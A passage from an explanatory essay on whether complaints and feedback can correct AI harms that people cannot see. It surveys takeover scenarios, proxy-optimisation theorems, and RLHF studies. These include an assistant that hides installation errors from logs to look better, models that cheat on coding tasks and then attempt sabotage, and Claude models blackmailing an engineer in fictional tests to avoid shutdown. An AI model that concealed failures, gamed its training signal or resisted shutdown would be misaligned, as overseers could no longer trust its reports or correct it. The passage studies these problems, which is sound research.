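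Christiano expected many people to have a vague sense that something had gone wrong. Some would back populist reform movements, though these would mostly aim at the wrong things. Educated people would disagree about whether society was in good shape, partly because incomes really would be rising for a while. There might never be a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong. In the correction loop, people would notice a problem but struggle to attribute it.

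He made a stronger claim about perception in the comments under the post. He imagined developers training AI to take actions that lead to videos people rate as acceptable. This should prevent the crudest disasters, since nobody would approve a video of robots killing people. But he thought the videos would still look fine after things had gone badly wrong, because seeing the problem would require understanding complicated facts "beyond human comprehension".

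Carl Shulman, who also writes about the long-term effects of AI, asked whether the AI might tamper with the camera, a danger Christiano had described elsewhere. Christiano thought developers could probably prevent this for a long time, because most plots to corrupt a camera would leave hints that a weaker AI could recognise. The videos he had in mind would therefore be genuine. But even a genuine video of ships arriving on time at a busy port would not show whether any human could still change where they go.

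Christiano was describing what failure would look like, but he thought it more likely that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. He also expected the loss of control to go unnoticed only briefly, with AI systems taking control by force perhaps a year or so after people lost the ability to steer. That would leave far less time to object than the slow decline that Kulveit and colleagues describe. In a later talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano said that in the most likely dangerous scenarios very few people would understand the most important domains. This is a weaker claim than saying nobody could understand them, and it leaves room for a few experts to raise the alarm.

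### The shrinking share of income that goes to workers

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking labour's share of the economy as one sign of human influence, and that share is falling in the United States. Employee pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income, the total income that production generates, in the third quarter of 2026, according to Commerce Department data cited in International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). The article adds that 2026 is on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. The economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% that quarter, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Relative disempowerment would look like this in its early stages, with the economy growing while workers' share of it shrinks.

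A falling labour share could also have several other causes. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* gives another official measure, but it uses a different definition, so the gap between 52.8% and 49.6% does not mean the share fell by three points in one quarter. EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026) reports that the share stayed between 60% and 65% after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001, two decades before ChatGPT. This weakens the case for blaming AI. It also appears to conflict with Kulveit and colleagues' statement that labour's share had stayed remarkably stable at around 60% for over a century.

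Sunil (2026), in *US workers' share of GDP falls to record low*, names automation, globalisation and weaker unions as causes of the decline. In July 2026, US Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr said in *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards* that there was little evidence that AI had displaced workers across the economy, though it may have made some jobs harder for young people to enter.

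It is also unclear whether the trend wrongs anyone. As International Business Times notes, workers are not necessarily earning less, because their share of income can fall just because profits grow faster than pay. Those profits belong to shareholders, who are also people, and many workers own shares through their pensions. A falling labour share therefore shows a larger share of income going to owners. It would show humans losing influence to AI only if AI systems also came to decide how the money was spent. Kulveit and colleagues want separate measures of this, which would be much better evidence than the labour share. Examples include the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems mostly make and the amount they spend without supervision.

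An individual worker can see labor's share of national income falling but has nothing to contest. American national income is about $33 trillion a year, so a fall of one percentage point is worth about $330 billion, or roughly $2,000 for each of some 160 million workers. A nurse who reads about the decline might reasonably want her $2,000 back. But her hospital may have given her a fair pay rise, and no other company owes her anything. She has no one to hold responsible and no way to force a response.

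People can still vote. Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026) reports that the American midterm elections in November 2026 swung partly on a backlash against the rapid AI build-out. So large numbers of people can object to a trend that none of them could challenge alone, and for now politicians have reason to listen. This is fairly strong evidence that the public won't remain unaware throughout a gradual loss of influence, but weaker evidence that the public can correct it, because no one can tell from an angry vote which objective to change.

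### Could people use AI to reverse the decline?

In his comments on Christiano's post, Shulman argued that a long, quiet decline would be unstable. If people had fairly well-aligned AI (AI that mostly did what they wanted), they would immediately use it to build better-aligned AI. They would then largely reverse problems such as Facebook manipulating people to get more clicks. If they had already lost the power to reverse such things, they would soon lose almost all control over the future. He therefore expected one extreme or the other, though he could imagine a patchwork in which AI took over some countries while people kept control of others.

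Shulman's reply seriously challenges the forecast of a slow decline, but it gives much less reason to think that people would notice the harm. His example is a problem that people already complain about, and they can ask an AI system to reverse a trend only if they know about it or the system tells them. A commenter called SoerenMind raised a related difficulty, that a somewhat aligned system might aim at the wrong thing when asked to improve alignment. The plan therefore works best if people can check the system's solutions, but if they could, supervising AI would have been fairly easy in the first place.

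In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano gave a reason why humans might fail to reverse a loss of influence. Once AI systems did nearly everything, he said, almost all the "people" doing anything in the world would not want humans to undo the change. His argument assumes that the systems would resist.

Kulveit and colleagues need no such assumption, because even loyal AI could leave people stuck. Suppose two rival delivery companies each ask an honest AI adviser whether to replace their dispatchers. Each adviser correctly says yes, because the other company will do it anyway. Both owners might prefer that neither company did so. The same advisers could help them negotiate an agreement to keep human staff and check that both sides honoured it, and Kulveit and colleagues propose AI delegates and better tools for bargaining. Whether Shulman is right about this kind of decline depends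 largely on whether AI eases such agreements faster than it intensifies competition. That seems quite possible with two companies but much harder with thousands in rival countries.

Other objections are also more about whether people will lose influence than whether they would notice. In the comments on *What failure looks like*, Tobias Baumann pointed out that human organisations have always pursued what is easy to measure, and asked why AI should make this worse. He argued that a generally intelligent system should be able to pursue goals that are hard to measure. Christiano agreed that AI need not have this weakness and said he was describing what seemed most likely to go wrong. Barr describes a possible future in which competition turns AI into a cheap commodity and its gains spread widely. If Baumann or Barr is right, there may be little disempowerment to notice, but neither shows that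 people would notice it if it happened.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, somewhat expected Christiano's first scenario to be solved by default, because people could use AI to improve their own reasoning as the systems grew more capable. They might then understand facts that were beyond human comprehension in 2019. Automation could also help because software can record its decisions in far more detail than a human office usually does, but the extra records would be useful only if a person or a trustworthy system could tell which of them mattered.

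*Critiquing “What failure looks like”* argues from a historical example. In the late 1940s the mathematician George Dantzig invented the simplex algorithm, a way of finding the best solution to a large class of planning problems. He later used it to choose his own diet and told his wife to feed him whatever diet the computer produced. The first answer included 500 gallons of vinegar. He removed vinegar from the list of foods, and the next answer included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more attempts, he settled for a common-sense diet.

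The story is reassuring only about an optimiser's obvious mistakes, because anyone can see that a person should not drink 500 gallons of vinegar. People would have accepted a diet that looked normal but lacked a nutrient nobody had yet identified. Sailors lived on such diets for centuries, and they could tell that they had scurvy but not what was missing from their food.

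## What happens to an objective that is corrected only for visible harms?

Dantzig could keep correcting his diet program because each new mistake was obvious. If some of its mistakes had been invisible to him, he would have stopped correcting it once only those were left.

Mathematical models of misspecified objectives give a reason to expect an uncorrected mistake to grow. If the qualities people can see and those they cannot draw on the same limited resources, a system that improves the visible qualities will tend to take resources from the others.

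### An incomplete objective and limited resources

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) presents the best-known model of this kind. A person cares about several attributes of the world and wants more of each. An AI system can change the world for her, but resources are limited, so at some point more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute has a lowest possible value. The person cannot list everything she cares about, so she gives the system a proxy that includes only some of the attributes, and the system increases the proxy as far as resources allow.

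Their first theorem is that if the system settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy has fallen to its lowest possible value. To see why, suppose a missing attribute were still above its minimum. The system could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to increase an attribute the proxy includes. That would raise the proxy, so the system could not yet have reached its final state.

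Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a service that recommends posts or videos. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True value is the sum of these four quantities, whose squares can add up to at most 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy objective because diversity is costly to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure.

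For example, suppose the service starts with 2 points each for revenue and engagement and 6 each for diversity and well-being, for a total of 16, and that no attribute can fall below zero. As the system raises revenue and engagement, the total can climb to 20, with all four attributes at 5. Designers who checked the results early would therefore see a real improvement. The total then falls, ending at 14.1, with revenue and engagement at 7.07 each and diversity and well-being at zero.

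The first theorem leaves open whether the person ends up worse off, since her gains on the mentioned attributes may outweigh her losses on the others. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that her overall loss can grow without limit under two conditions. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must eventually become either impossible or bad. (Mathematically, the feasible states that are at least as good as any given level form a compact set.) Diminishing returns on every attribute help to produce this condition. Second, some unmentioned attribute must be able to fall low enough.

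The philosopher Sven Neth points out in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026) that the second condition matters a great deal. In one of his examples, value is happiness plus beauty, and the proxy is happiness alone. Whatever the starting point, the system ends with about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. Someone who began with 3 of each is worse off, but someone who began with 2 of each is slightly better off, because beauty could not fall below zero. Neth also objects that the compactness condition is too strong, since it excludes any measure of value with a worst possible level. Proxies can fail even when there is a limit to how bad things can get.

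Neth offers a simpler condition, which he calls Actual Balance. It holds when some attribute missing from the proxy is above its minimum today, and every attainable state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today's. If a university department rewards its staff for the number of papers they publish, the condition holds as long as no quantity of worthless papers would be better than what the department produces now. When the condition holds, the first theorem implies that a system that maximises the proxy must eventually leave people worse off than they started. The condition is plausible for most things people value. But like the original theorems, it concerns the long run and does not show how soon the harm arrives.

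### What the person correcting the proxy has to see

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also study a remedy in which the system keeps every attribute missing from the proxy exactly as it was. Any gain on the proxy would then be a real gain. They admit it is hard to make a system preserve a large set of things nobody has listed.

The other remedy is close to what people hope for from contestation. At regular intervals, a human looks at the world and either gives the system a new proxy or switches it off. This does not help against a system that might destroy a great deal for a tiny gain on the proxy, because the only safe choice is then to switch it off immediately. So Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume an efficient system, which lowers attributes missing from the proxy only to the extent that this frees resources for those included. They prove that the human can then secure steady improvement by always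 choosing the attributes where a little more of the resource would currently add the most value, provided the system changes the world slowly enough for the human to keep up. If the system meets the stricter condition of leaving all missing attributes untouched at every step, the process can reach the best attainable state.

This result is encouraging for correction over time, but the human in the model sees the whole state of the world at every step and knows how much each attribute matters at the moment. As a neglected attribute shrinks, a little more of it typically becomes more valuable, so she should add it to the proxy next. A person who cannot see that attribute will not know that it is shrinking. Neth similarly objects that people use proxies in the first place because they are limited in what they can measure.

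Neth suggests a much less demanding procedure that he calls "chill optimization". People need only notice whether things are getting better or worse overall, and stop the system when they get worse. This seems sensible for public policy, but Neth acknowledges that the damage may be delayed, may involve things nobody can measure, or may have some other cause.

### A worked example with two qualities

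An invented example shows how partial complaints change what a system does. A company sells an AI system that builds websites for shopkeepers. For each site, the system has ten units of effort and puts *V* of them into visible quality, such as speed and appearance, and *H* into hidden quality, such as security. The true value of a site is √*V* + √*H*, so each further unit of either kind adds less than the one before.

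Customers complain about every visible fault but discover and report a hidden one only with probability *p*. The company adjusts the system to reduce complaints, so in practice the system maximises √*V* + *p*√*H*.

At the best split by this standard, moving a little effort from one side to the other gains nothing. The last bit of effort must therefore add the same value on both sides, so 1/(2√*V*) = *p*/(2√*H*). Rearranging gives √*H* = *p*√*V*, and squaring gives *V*/*H* = 1/*p*². If customers discover half of the hidden faults, the system puts four times as much effort into what they can see as into what they can't. If they discover a tenth, it puts in a hundred times as much.

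| Chance that a hidden fault leads to a complaint | Effort on visible quality | Effort on hidden quality | Visible value, √*V* | True value, √*V* + √*H* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 2 | 2.83 | 4.24 |
| 0.1 | 9.9 | 0.1 | 3.15 | 3.46 |
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

Now suppose the company first built the system to divide its effort equally, then began adjusting it in response to complaints, with *p* = 0.1. Visible value rises by 41%, while effort on security falls from 5 units to 0.1. Responding to the customers' complaints has made their hidden problem worse. The company's own measure of the sites' value, √*V* + *p*√*H*, rises by 29%, although their true value falls by 23%. Neth's procedure of stopping when things get worse would not have prevented this, because the only available signal was improving.

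At that point an extra unit of effort on security would do ten times as much good as one on appearance (in general, 1/*p* times as much). Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's well-informed human would move effort to security at once.

In the example, raising *p* from 0 to 0.5 recovers 82% of the value lost when hidden faults never lead to complaints, so people do not have to notice every harm for complaints to work fairly well. A more capable system can also make up for missed harms by producing more value overall. With twenty units of effort and *p* = 0.1, a site is worth 4.89, which is more than a site built with ten units and perfect complaints. Its owner is better off overall, but the site gets only 0.2 units of effort on security instead of 5. If a stolen customer list could ruin him, a sum of two square roots is the wrong way to measure what he cares about.

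The result depends on several simplifications. Visible and hidden quality compete for a fixed supply of effort, but in practice a careful programmer may improve both at once, and a correction for a visible fault may spread to hidden ones. The result also depends on the returns to effort, because if every unit were worth the same wherever it went, shifting effort from security to appearance would not reduce total value. The company responds only to complaints, when a real company might employ security engineers, fear a lawsuit or simply care. Finally, *p* is fixed, but a system that could also make hidden faults harder to discover might do so, since that would reduce complaints as effectively as fixing the faults.

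Including every attribute in the objective would not be enough either, since the company's measure already includes security but gives it too little weight. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, consider proxies that rise with everything people care about but trade one thing off against another at the wrong rate. Such a proxy can lead to any outcome in which nothing can improve without something else getting worse, including the one of these that people like least. In their example, a restaurant's AI manager counts both meals served and customer satisfaction, and ends up sacrificing satisfaction entirely. Cross and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem shows that such proxies exist, not that they are likely.

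### Complaints against the Los Angeles police

Los Angeles provides a partial test of Paul Christiano's worry about police who are judged by how few complaints they receive. The city's police department tightened its oversight of officers in 1998, around the time of the Rampart misconduct scandal, and relaxed it in late 2002. According to ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, the department used public complaints to investigate officers under the 1998 reform.

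Officers responded with what they called "drive and wave". Canice Prendergast (2021), in *Drive and Wave*, found that arrests per crime fell by 40% after accountability rose, then returned to their original level when accountability fell. For narcotics and prostitution, arrests fell by almost half before recovering. He found no such change at the Los Angeles Sheriff's Department, even at stations surrounded by areas that the city's police patrolled. This comparison and the recovery after 2002 are good evidence that oversight caused the change.

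A person the police mistreat during an arrest knows what happened and which officers did it. Someone robbed by a man the police might have arrested last month knows about the robbery, but has no particular officer to complain about. According to a summary from the Becker Friedman Institute, also at Chicago, the reforms focused on the police and suspects, and oversight should also give victims a role.

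Fewer arrests are not bad in themselves, and some of the arrests that officers stopped making may have been unjustified. But ProMarket also reports an increase in homicides, which would be a serious harm. The victims of crime noticed their harm, so this is strictly a case of failed attribution rather than unperceived harm. It still fits the two-quality example, because the police did less of what drew complaints and the resulting harm fell on people whom the complaints system did not cover.

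### Evaluators who fill in what they did not see

People usually guess at the value of what they cannot see instead of treating it as worthless. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) includes this guessing in a model of RLHF under partial observability, where the people judging a system see only part of what it does or causes.

In Lang and colleagues' model, the evaluator sees part of what happened and assigns probabilities to everything that could have produced what she saw. She judges the outcome by its average value under those probabilities, which they call the observation return, *G*obs. The true value of what happened is *G*. Standard RLHF treats her judgments as if she had seen everything, so with enough comparisons it learns *G*obs instead of *G* and trains the system to do whatever looks best to her.

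The difference between *G*obs and *G* is her overestimation error when *G*obs is higher and her underestimation error when it is lower. Lang and colleagues use these errors to define two ways training can go wrong, both judged against the truly best behaviour.

* Deceptive inflation means that the system increases the evaluator's average overestimation error and thereby looks better than the best behaviour would.
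* Overjustification means that the system reduces her average underestimation error but does less good than the best behaviour would.

Overjustification can be harmful even though it leaves the evaluator better informed. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who has an hour a week with an adviser. Fifteen minutes would be enough to explain last week's work, leaving the rest for planning. If the student spends the whole hour proving how hard he worked, the adviser gets a more accurate picture, but they have no time left to plan.

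They prove in Theorem 4.5 that if the behaviour RLHF selects is not truly the best, and RLHF would not select the best behaviour, then the selected behaviour must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The theorem assumes that what happened fully determines what the evaluator sees.

On average, how good a behaviour looks equals how good it is, plus the overestimation error, minus the underestimation error. The selected behaviour looks better than the best one but is worth less, so the gap between its looks and its worth must be larger. This requires either more overestimation, which means the system has inflated its performance, or less underestimation, which means it has overjustified.

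This argument does not require an AI system to have intentions. According to *Alignment via Generalization* (2026), optimising an incomplete criterion can be enough, and more capable models can exploit subtler gaps in a proxy. Wen and colleagues' experiment, in which evaluators accepted more wrong answers after RLHF, looks like a case of deceptive inflation.

### Hiding an error message

Lang and colleagues' main example is an AI assistant that installs software. It first installs the drivers for an Nvidia graphics chip and can then try to install CUDA, a package for running computations on the chip. The evaluator sees only a log. The assistant can add a short instruction that keeps error messages out of the log, so a failed attempt doesn't appear there.

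The drivers alone are worth 1 point, and the drivers with CUDA are worth 11. A failed attempt brings the total to −4 if it appears in the log, and to −4 − *r* if the assistant hides it, where *r* is how much the evaluator dislikes concealment. When the log shows only the drivers, she cannot tell whether the assistant stopped there or hid a failure. If she assigns probability *q* to a hidden failure, the expected value of such a log to her is 1 − *q*(5 + *r*) points.

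Hiding a failure looks better than admitting it when 1 − *q*(5 + *r*) is greater than −4, or equivalently when *q* is less than 5/(5 + *r*). If *r* is 5, hiding looks better until the evaluator thinks the chance of a hidden failure is at least 50%. The table assumes that *r* is 5, the evaluator's suspicion is 20%, and the installation has an even chance of succeeding.

| What the assistant does after installing the drivers | True value | How good it looks |
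|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −1 |
| Tries CUDA and logs any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides any error | 1 | 5 |

The evaluator would be furious to learn that the assistant had hidden a failure, but her ratings teach it to hide failures. In Lang and colleagues' simulations, the assistant switched from hiding failures to logging them honestly exactly where the formula predicts.

Making the evaluator more suspicious would fix this case but cause mistakes in others. Suppose the installation has only a 20% chance of succeeding. The assistant should now stop, because stopping is worth 1 point and an honest attempt is worth −1 on average. But stopping also leaves a quiet log, and if the evaluator is 80% sure that a quiet log conceals a failure, she values stopping at −7 on average. The assistant therefore makes the risky attempt to avoid looking dishonest.

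In a second example, the software package NumPy shows no message when it installs correctly. An evaluator who assumes that silence means success teaches the assistant to skip the installation and take the credit, while one who distrusts silence teaches it to produce a long log that she would rather not read. No amount of suspicion is right for every task. The errors would cancel out on average if the evaluator knew exactly how the assistant behaves and reasoned perfectly about it, but Lang and colleagues consider this unrealistic.

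### When the blind spots are known

Much of this trouble arises because the training process does not account for what the evaluator could not see. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was meant to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching on video sometimes approved when the hand was merely in front of the ball. If the developers had known that the evaluators believed the hand was grasping the ball, they could have credited the approval to grasping and trained the robot to do that.

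The website example has the same kind of solution. If the company knows that only a tenth of hidden faults lead to complaints, it can count each complaint ten times. The measure becomes √*V* + √*H*, and the system goes back to splitting its effort equally. A rough estimate also helps. If the company wrongly thinks that a fifth of hidden faults lead to complaints, it counts each complaint five times, and a site is worth 4.24, compared with 3.46 without the correction. The method fails if *p* is zero, because there are no complaints to multiply.

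Lang and colleagues work out in general how much of an evaluator's values a learning system can recover from her feedback, assuming it knows her beliefs exactly and has unlimited comparisons. The system cannot distinguish between two accounts of her values if both would lead her to make the same choices about everything she could ever see. Lang and colleagues call what remains undetermined the ambiguity. When the ambiguity is zero, her feedback identifies her values, apart from an added constant that doesn't affect what the system should do.

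The NumPy example has no ambiguity, but the CUDA example does, because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant was set to hide errors. Her choices therefore reveal only the average value she places on success with errors hidden and success with errors shown. An objective that gives an enormous reward for success with errors hidden fits her feedback perfectly, and would teach the assistant to hide them.

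Lang and colleagues tested the correction on four versions of these tasks with a simulated evaluator. Standard RLHF found the best behaviour in none of them, while RLHF that modelled the evaluator's beliefs found it in three. They attribute one of these successes to luck, because their theory predicted that ambiguity would remain there. They also prove that without ambiguity, a small enough error in modelling the evaluator's beliefs causes only a small error in the learned objective. If ambiguity remains, an objective that fits the evaluator's feedback can be even worse than the one standard RLHF would have learned.

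No one can assign probabilities to every possible history of a computer, so Lang and Forré describe an evaluator's beliefs in terms of features, such as whether the hand grasped the ball or whether a proof is correct. The model also covers evaluators who can see everything but lack the skill to judge it. Lang and Forré prove that the true objective can be recovered if the evaluator's beliefs across all the cases she is shown are varied enough to reconstruct every combination of features that can really occur. She can be wrong about many cases, as long as the developers know how she is wrong.

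That proviso is hard to meet. Lang and Forré concede that nobody has a list of the features people use, let alone a precise model of their beliefs, and they make the preliminary suggestion that large AI models could supply an approximation. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) notes that modelling evaluators' beliefs requires either tasks with known right answers or beliefs that can be measured, which limits its use in open-ended interactions. People's blind spots are hardest to identify in open-ended advice and research.

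### From paid raters to people who complain

Lang and colleagues' evaluators are raters who compare whatever a company shows them. The central argument also applies to people who complain, because they too see only part of what a system does, guess the rest and react to how things look. A company that keeps adjusting its system until complaints fall rewards anything that makes outcomes look acceptable, including concealment. It may also get the equivalent of overjustification, such as an assistant that asks for confirmation before every trivial step so that nobody can blame it later.

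The largest difference is that people affected by a system can stay silent. A rater who sees two outcomes has to choose one, so every comparison yields some information. Most affected people never say anything, and as with the New York hospital patients, their silence is almost no evidence that nothing is wrong. To apply Lang and colleagues' correction, a company would have to model why people stay silent as well as what they believe, and different combinations of the two can produce the same complaints.

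The model also has one evaluator with fixed values, whereas complaints come from many people who want different things and differ in how readily they complain. If pensioners rarely complain and students often do, a system adjusted in response to complaints will drift towards what students want, even if both groups perceive harms equally well.

Complainants have a timing advantage over raters, who usually judge an answer before anyone has acted on it. A complainant has often lived with the result. *RLHS* (2025) argues that misalignment arises in RLHF whenever evaluators are seriously uncertain about what is happening now or what will follow, and proposes giving them simulated hindsight. Complainants have actual hindsight. A shopkeeper who approved his website in January may know by June that it loses orders, but hindsight does not help him with a leak he never hears about.

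Complainants may also know facts about their own lives that no rater could, just as the wearer in Dewey's example knows where the shoe pinches. But a complaint often mixes what a person wants with a theory of how to get it, and Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, prove that in some settings even a slight mixture of the two is disastrous. Their abstract example resembles a clinic where a patient loses 1 point for each day in the waiting room and gains 100 from treatment, but years pass after each treatment before he can have another. Patients value the waiting room because it leads to treatment. If a system learns from that preference to give 5 points for every day of waiting, it can score more by keeping a patient there for ever than by treating him, and its score never reflects the point he loses each day.

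Lang and colleagues make two further assumptions that are more favorable than real conditions. They assume that what the evaluator sees depends only on the state of the world, and that the AI system does not report its own results. They mention an assistant that manages someone's savings and falsely tells her they are growing. Many users already learn what an AI agent did from its own summary, so the system influences the evidence they would use to make a complaint.

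The theorems also assume that training fully maximizes the learned objective. A company that reads its complaints twice a year and makes a few changes optimizes far less than that, so it may do little damage to hidden quality, though it also corrects visible harms slowly. Retraining the system on complaints every night would fix visible faults much faster, but it would also come closer to the conditions the theorems assume.

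## Does fixing the errors people see also fix the ones they miss?

In the website example, effort spent on what customers can see is taken from what they can't, so complaints about appearance make security worse. But a slow page and an exposed customer list may share a cause, such as the system's tendency to write code hastily. If the company responds to complaints about slow pages by training the system out of that tendency, customers also get better security, even though none of them asked for it. If errors usually share causes, contestation can correct harms that nobody notices, and much of the case against relying on it fails.

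Suppose the system makes 100 visible and 100 hidden faults in every thousand sites, and training in response to complaints removes 80 of the visible ones. If all the faults come from haste, about 20 hidden faults should remain. If only half of the hidden faults come from haste, about 60 will remain. If the system has only learned which parts of a site customers try out, all 100 will remain. Complaints fall by 80% in every case, so the company can't use them to work out how many hidden faults are left.

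Correcting the errors people see should also correct the ones they miss if the same disposition produces both and training changes that disposition, but not if the system instead learns what reviewers can detect. The latter happened to the programming model that Wen and colleagues trained, which won more approval without becoming much more accurate.

### Strong students and weak teachers

When supervisors miss errors, some of what they teach a system is wrong. Researchers can test whether a capable system copies these mistakes by using a small AI model in place of the human supervisor. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, did this at OpenAI with models from the GPT-4 family. They trained a small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, many of which it got wrong. They then trained a much larger model on those labels. They also trained another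 copy of the larger model on correct answers to see how well it could do.

Their measure is the performance gap recovered:

(student's score − teacher's score) / (score with perfect teaching − teacher's score)

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the perfectly taught copy 90%, the student has recovered half the gap. A student that copied its teacher exactly would also score 60% and recover none of it.

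On 22 sets of language questions, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when its teacher was at the level of GPT-2, a model from 2019. It recovered nearly 80% when Burns and colleagues also rewarded it for confidence in its own answers, even where these contradicted the teacher's. On chess puzzles, students recovered anywhere from almost nothing with the weakest teachers to over 40% when teacher and student were closer in ability. Results were worst for predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, where students usually recovered only about 10%.

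The method can work because a large model has already learned a lot from its training text, so the labels mainly have to show it which task to do. The teacher's mistakes may also be hard to copy, and larger students copied fewer of them than smaller students did. But when the gap in ability between teacher and student was large, students often improved at first and then got worse as they began to learn the mistakes.

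The preference task most resembles learning from ratings and complaints, so its poor result matters more here than the good results on language questions. Researchers have since used AI to do far better on a similar task. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues report that two people spent seven days tuning earlier methods and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine AI agents then recovered 97% in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

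The result is striking, but both teacher and student were small models, and the agents could check their ideas against hidden correct answers without limit. Such answers aren't available when nobody can judge the work. When the researchers tried one of the agents' better ideas on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, its score rose by half a point, which could have been chance.

Students can also do worse than their teachers when conditions change. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), this happened with 11 of 19 kinds of image corruption.

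### From easy cases to hard ones

People's complaints may be quite reliable when errors are obvious, so a company could train a system only on those complaints and hope that it also improves where people cannot judge it. Researchers simulate this by training models on easy problems and testing them on hard ones.

Early results were encouraging. Peter Hase and colleagues found in 2024 that models trained on easy questions often did about as well on hard ones as models trained on hard questions, according to *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025). Kordi and colleagues suspected that such studies had defined "hard" too loosely. They used the records of thousands of language models on six sets of test questions to estimate each question's difficulty, *β*, and each model's ability, *θ*. Their formula gives the probability of a correct answer as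 1 / (1 + e^(*β* − *θ*)), so a model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has an even chance of answering it correctly.

The researchers divided each dataset into ten levels of difficulty, trained models on one level at a time and tested them on the others. Training helped most at neighbouring levels and less as the gap grew, and models sometimes ended up worse than before training. If unnoticed errors are much harder than the ones people complain about, corrections are less likely to carry over to them.

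The training method may explain part of the disagreement. Kordi and colleagues had their models imitate correct answers. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026), training on easy problems, such as planning tasks with fewer steps, improved performance on hard ones with every method except plain imitation. The gains mostly vanished when the same procedure appeared in a different form. *MetaLint* (2025) is closer to the shopkeeper's problem because it trained models on coding faults that a simple tool can detect and tested them on faults that are harder to define. Imitation made one model worse at the hard faults and another slightly better. *MetaLint* then trained models on comparisons between better and worse answers to help them apply what they had learned to the hard faults.

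Kordi and colleagues also found that the questions people consider hard often differ from the ones that are hard for models. An error that people can hardly see may therefore be easy for the system to avoid, but a correction can also fail on a case that looks simple to a person.

### When a narrow lesson spreads

The clearest evidence that different kinds of misconduct can share a cause comes from an experiment by Jan Betley and colleagues (2025). *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes and extends it. The original team trained language models to write insecure code without warning the user. The models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with programming. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on one narrow kind of bad conduct makes a model behave badly in many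 unrelated situations.

Betley and colleagues included two controls. Models did not become broadly misaligned when they were trained on secure code, or when they were trained on the same insecure code but the user had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. In the second control, the code was just as insecure, but writing it no longer implied bad intentions. This suggests that models learned something about what kind of assistant they were, as well as how to write code.

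*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) traces the effect to a small set of patterns in a model's internal activity that existed before the narrow training. Removing these patterns throughout training reduced the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to a model without that training raised the rate to as much as 45.4%. Training on four unrelated kinds of bad data involved the same patterns, as one would expect if a single disposition caused many kinds of misconduct.

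The effect is well established. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) lists replications with other kinds of data, including bad medical advice, and with several types of model. But *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) treats the reason the effect spreads so widely as an open question, and reports that the measured rates change substantially when different judges score the same answers.

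Broad generalisation helps if a correction teaches the system to be careful or honest, because the system may then behave that way in work that nobody can check. But it can also spread bad behaviour if people unknowingly reward a trick. For example, if customers reward a system for a payment page that only appears to work, the system may learn to fake payment pages, or it may learn to deceive people more generally.

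Something like the second outcome happened at Anthropic. A model learned to cheat on real programming exercises during training, then attempted sabotage and cooperated with malicious users, according to an abstract quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*. Researchers gave it standard safety training with chat-like prompts. It then behaved well in chat-like tests but, as Dubiński and colleagues note, still misbehaved in other contexts.

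Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% helpful conversation. On standard questions, fewer than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned. When they asked the same questions with instructions to format the answer like computer code, the rate was 22.3%. The format resembled the insecure code in the training data and triggered the misaligned behavior. A company that tested only ordinary conversations would have missed the problem.

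They also tried correcting a model after it had become misaligned, which is closer to what contestation does. They trained GPT-4o entirely on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of good conversation. Its misconduct almost disappeared on the standard test and fell to 0.41% under the code-like instructions, which was still about ten times the rate without them. By comparison, a GPT-4o model trained on 90% insecure code gave misaligned answers 25% of the time under the same instructions. The correction therefore probably removed most of the hidden misconduct too, but what remained could matter a great deal in a system with millions of users.

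### Teaching the reasons

If corrections spread by changing a system's disposition, teaching the system why an action is wrong should help. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*. Anthropic's Claude 4 models had sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional scenarios to prevent a shutdown. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 several kinds of extra training and measured its average rate of misconduct in three scenarios, involving blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime. They measured the amount of training in tokens, the word fragments that language models process.

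| Examples used for training | Tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | None | 22% |
| Claude resists temptations like those in the test | 30 million | 15% |
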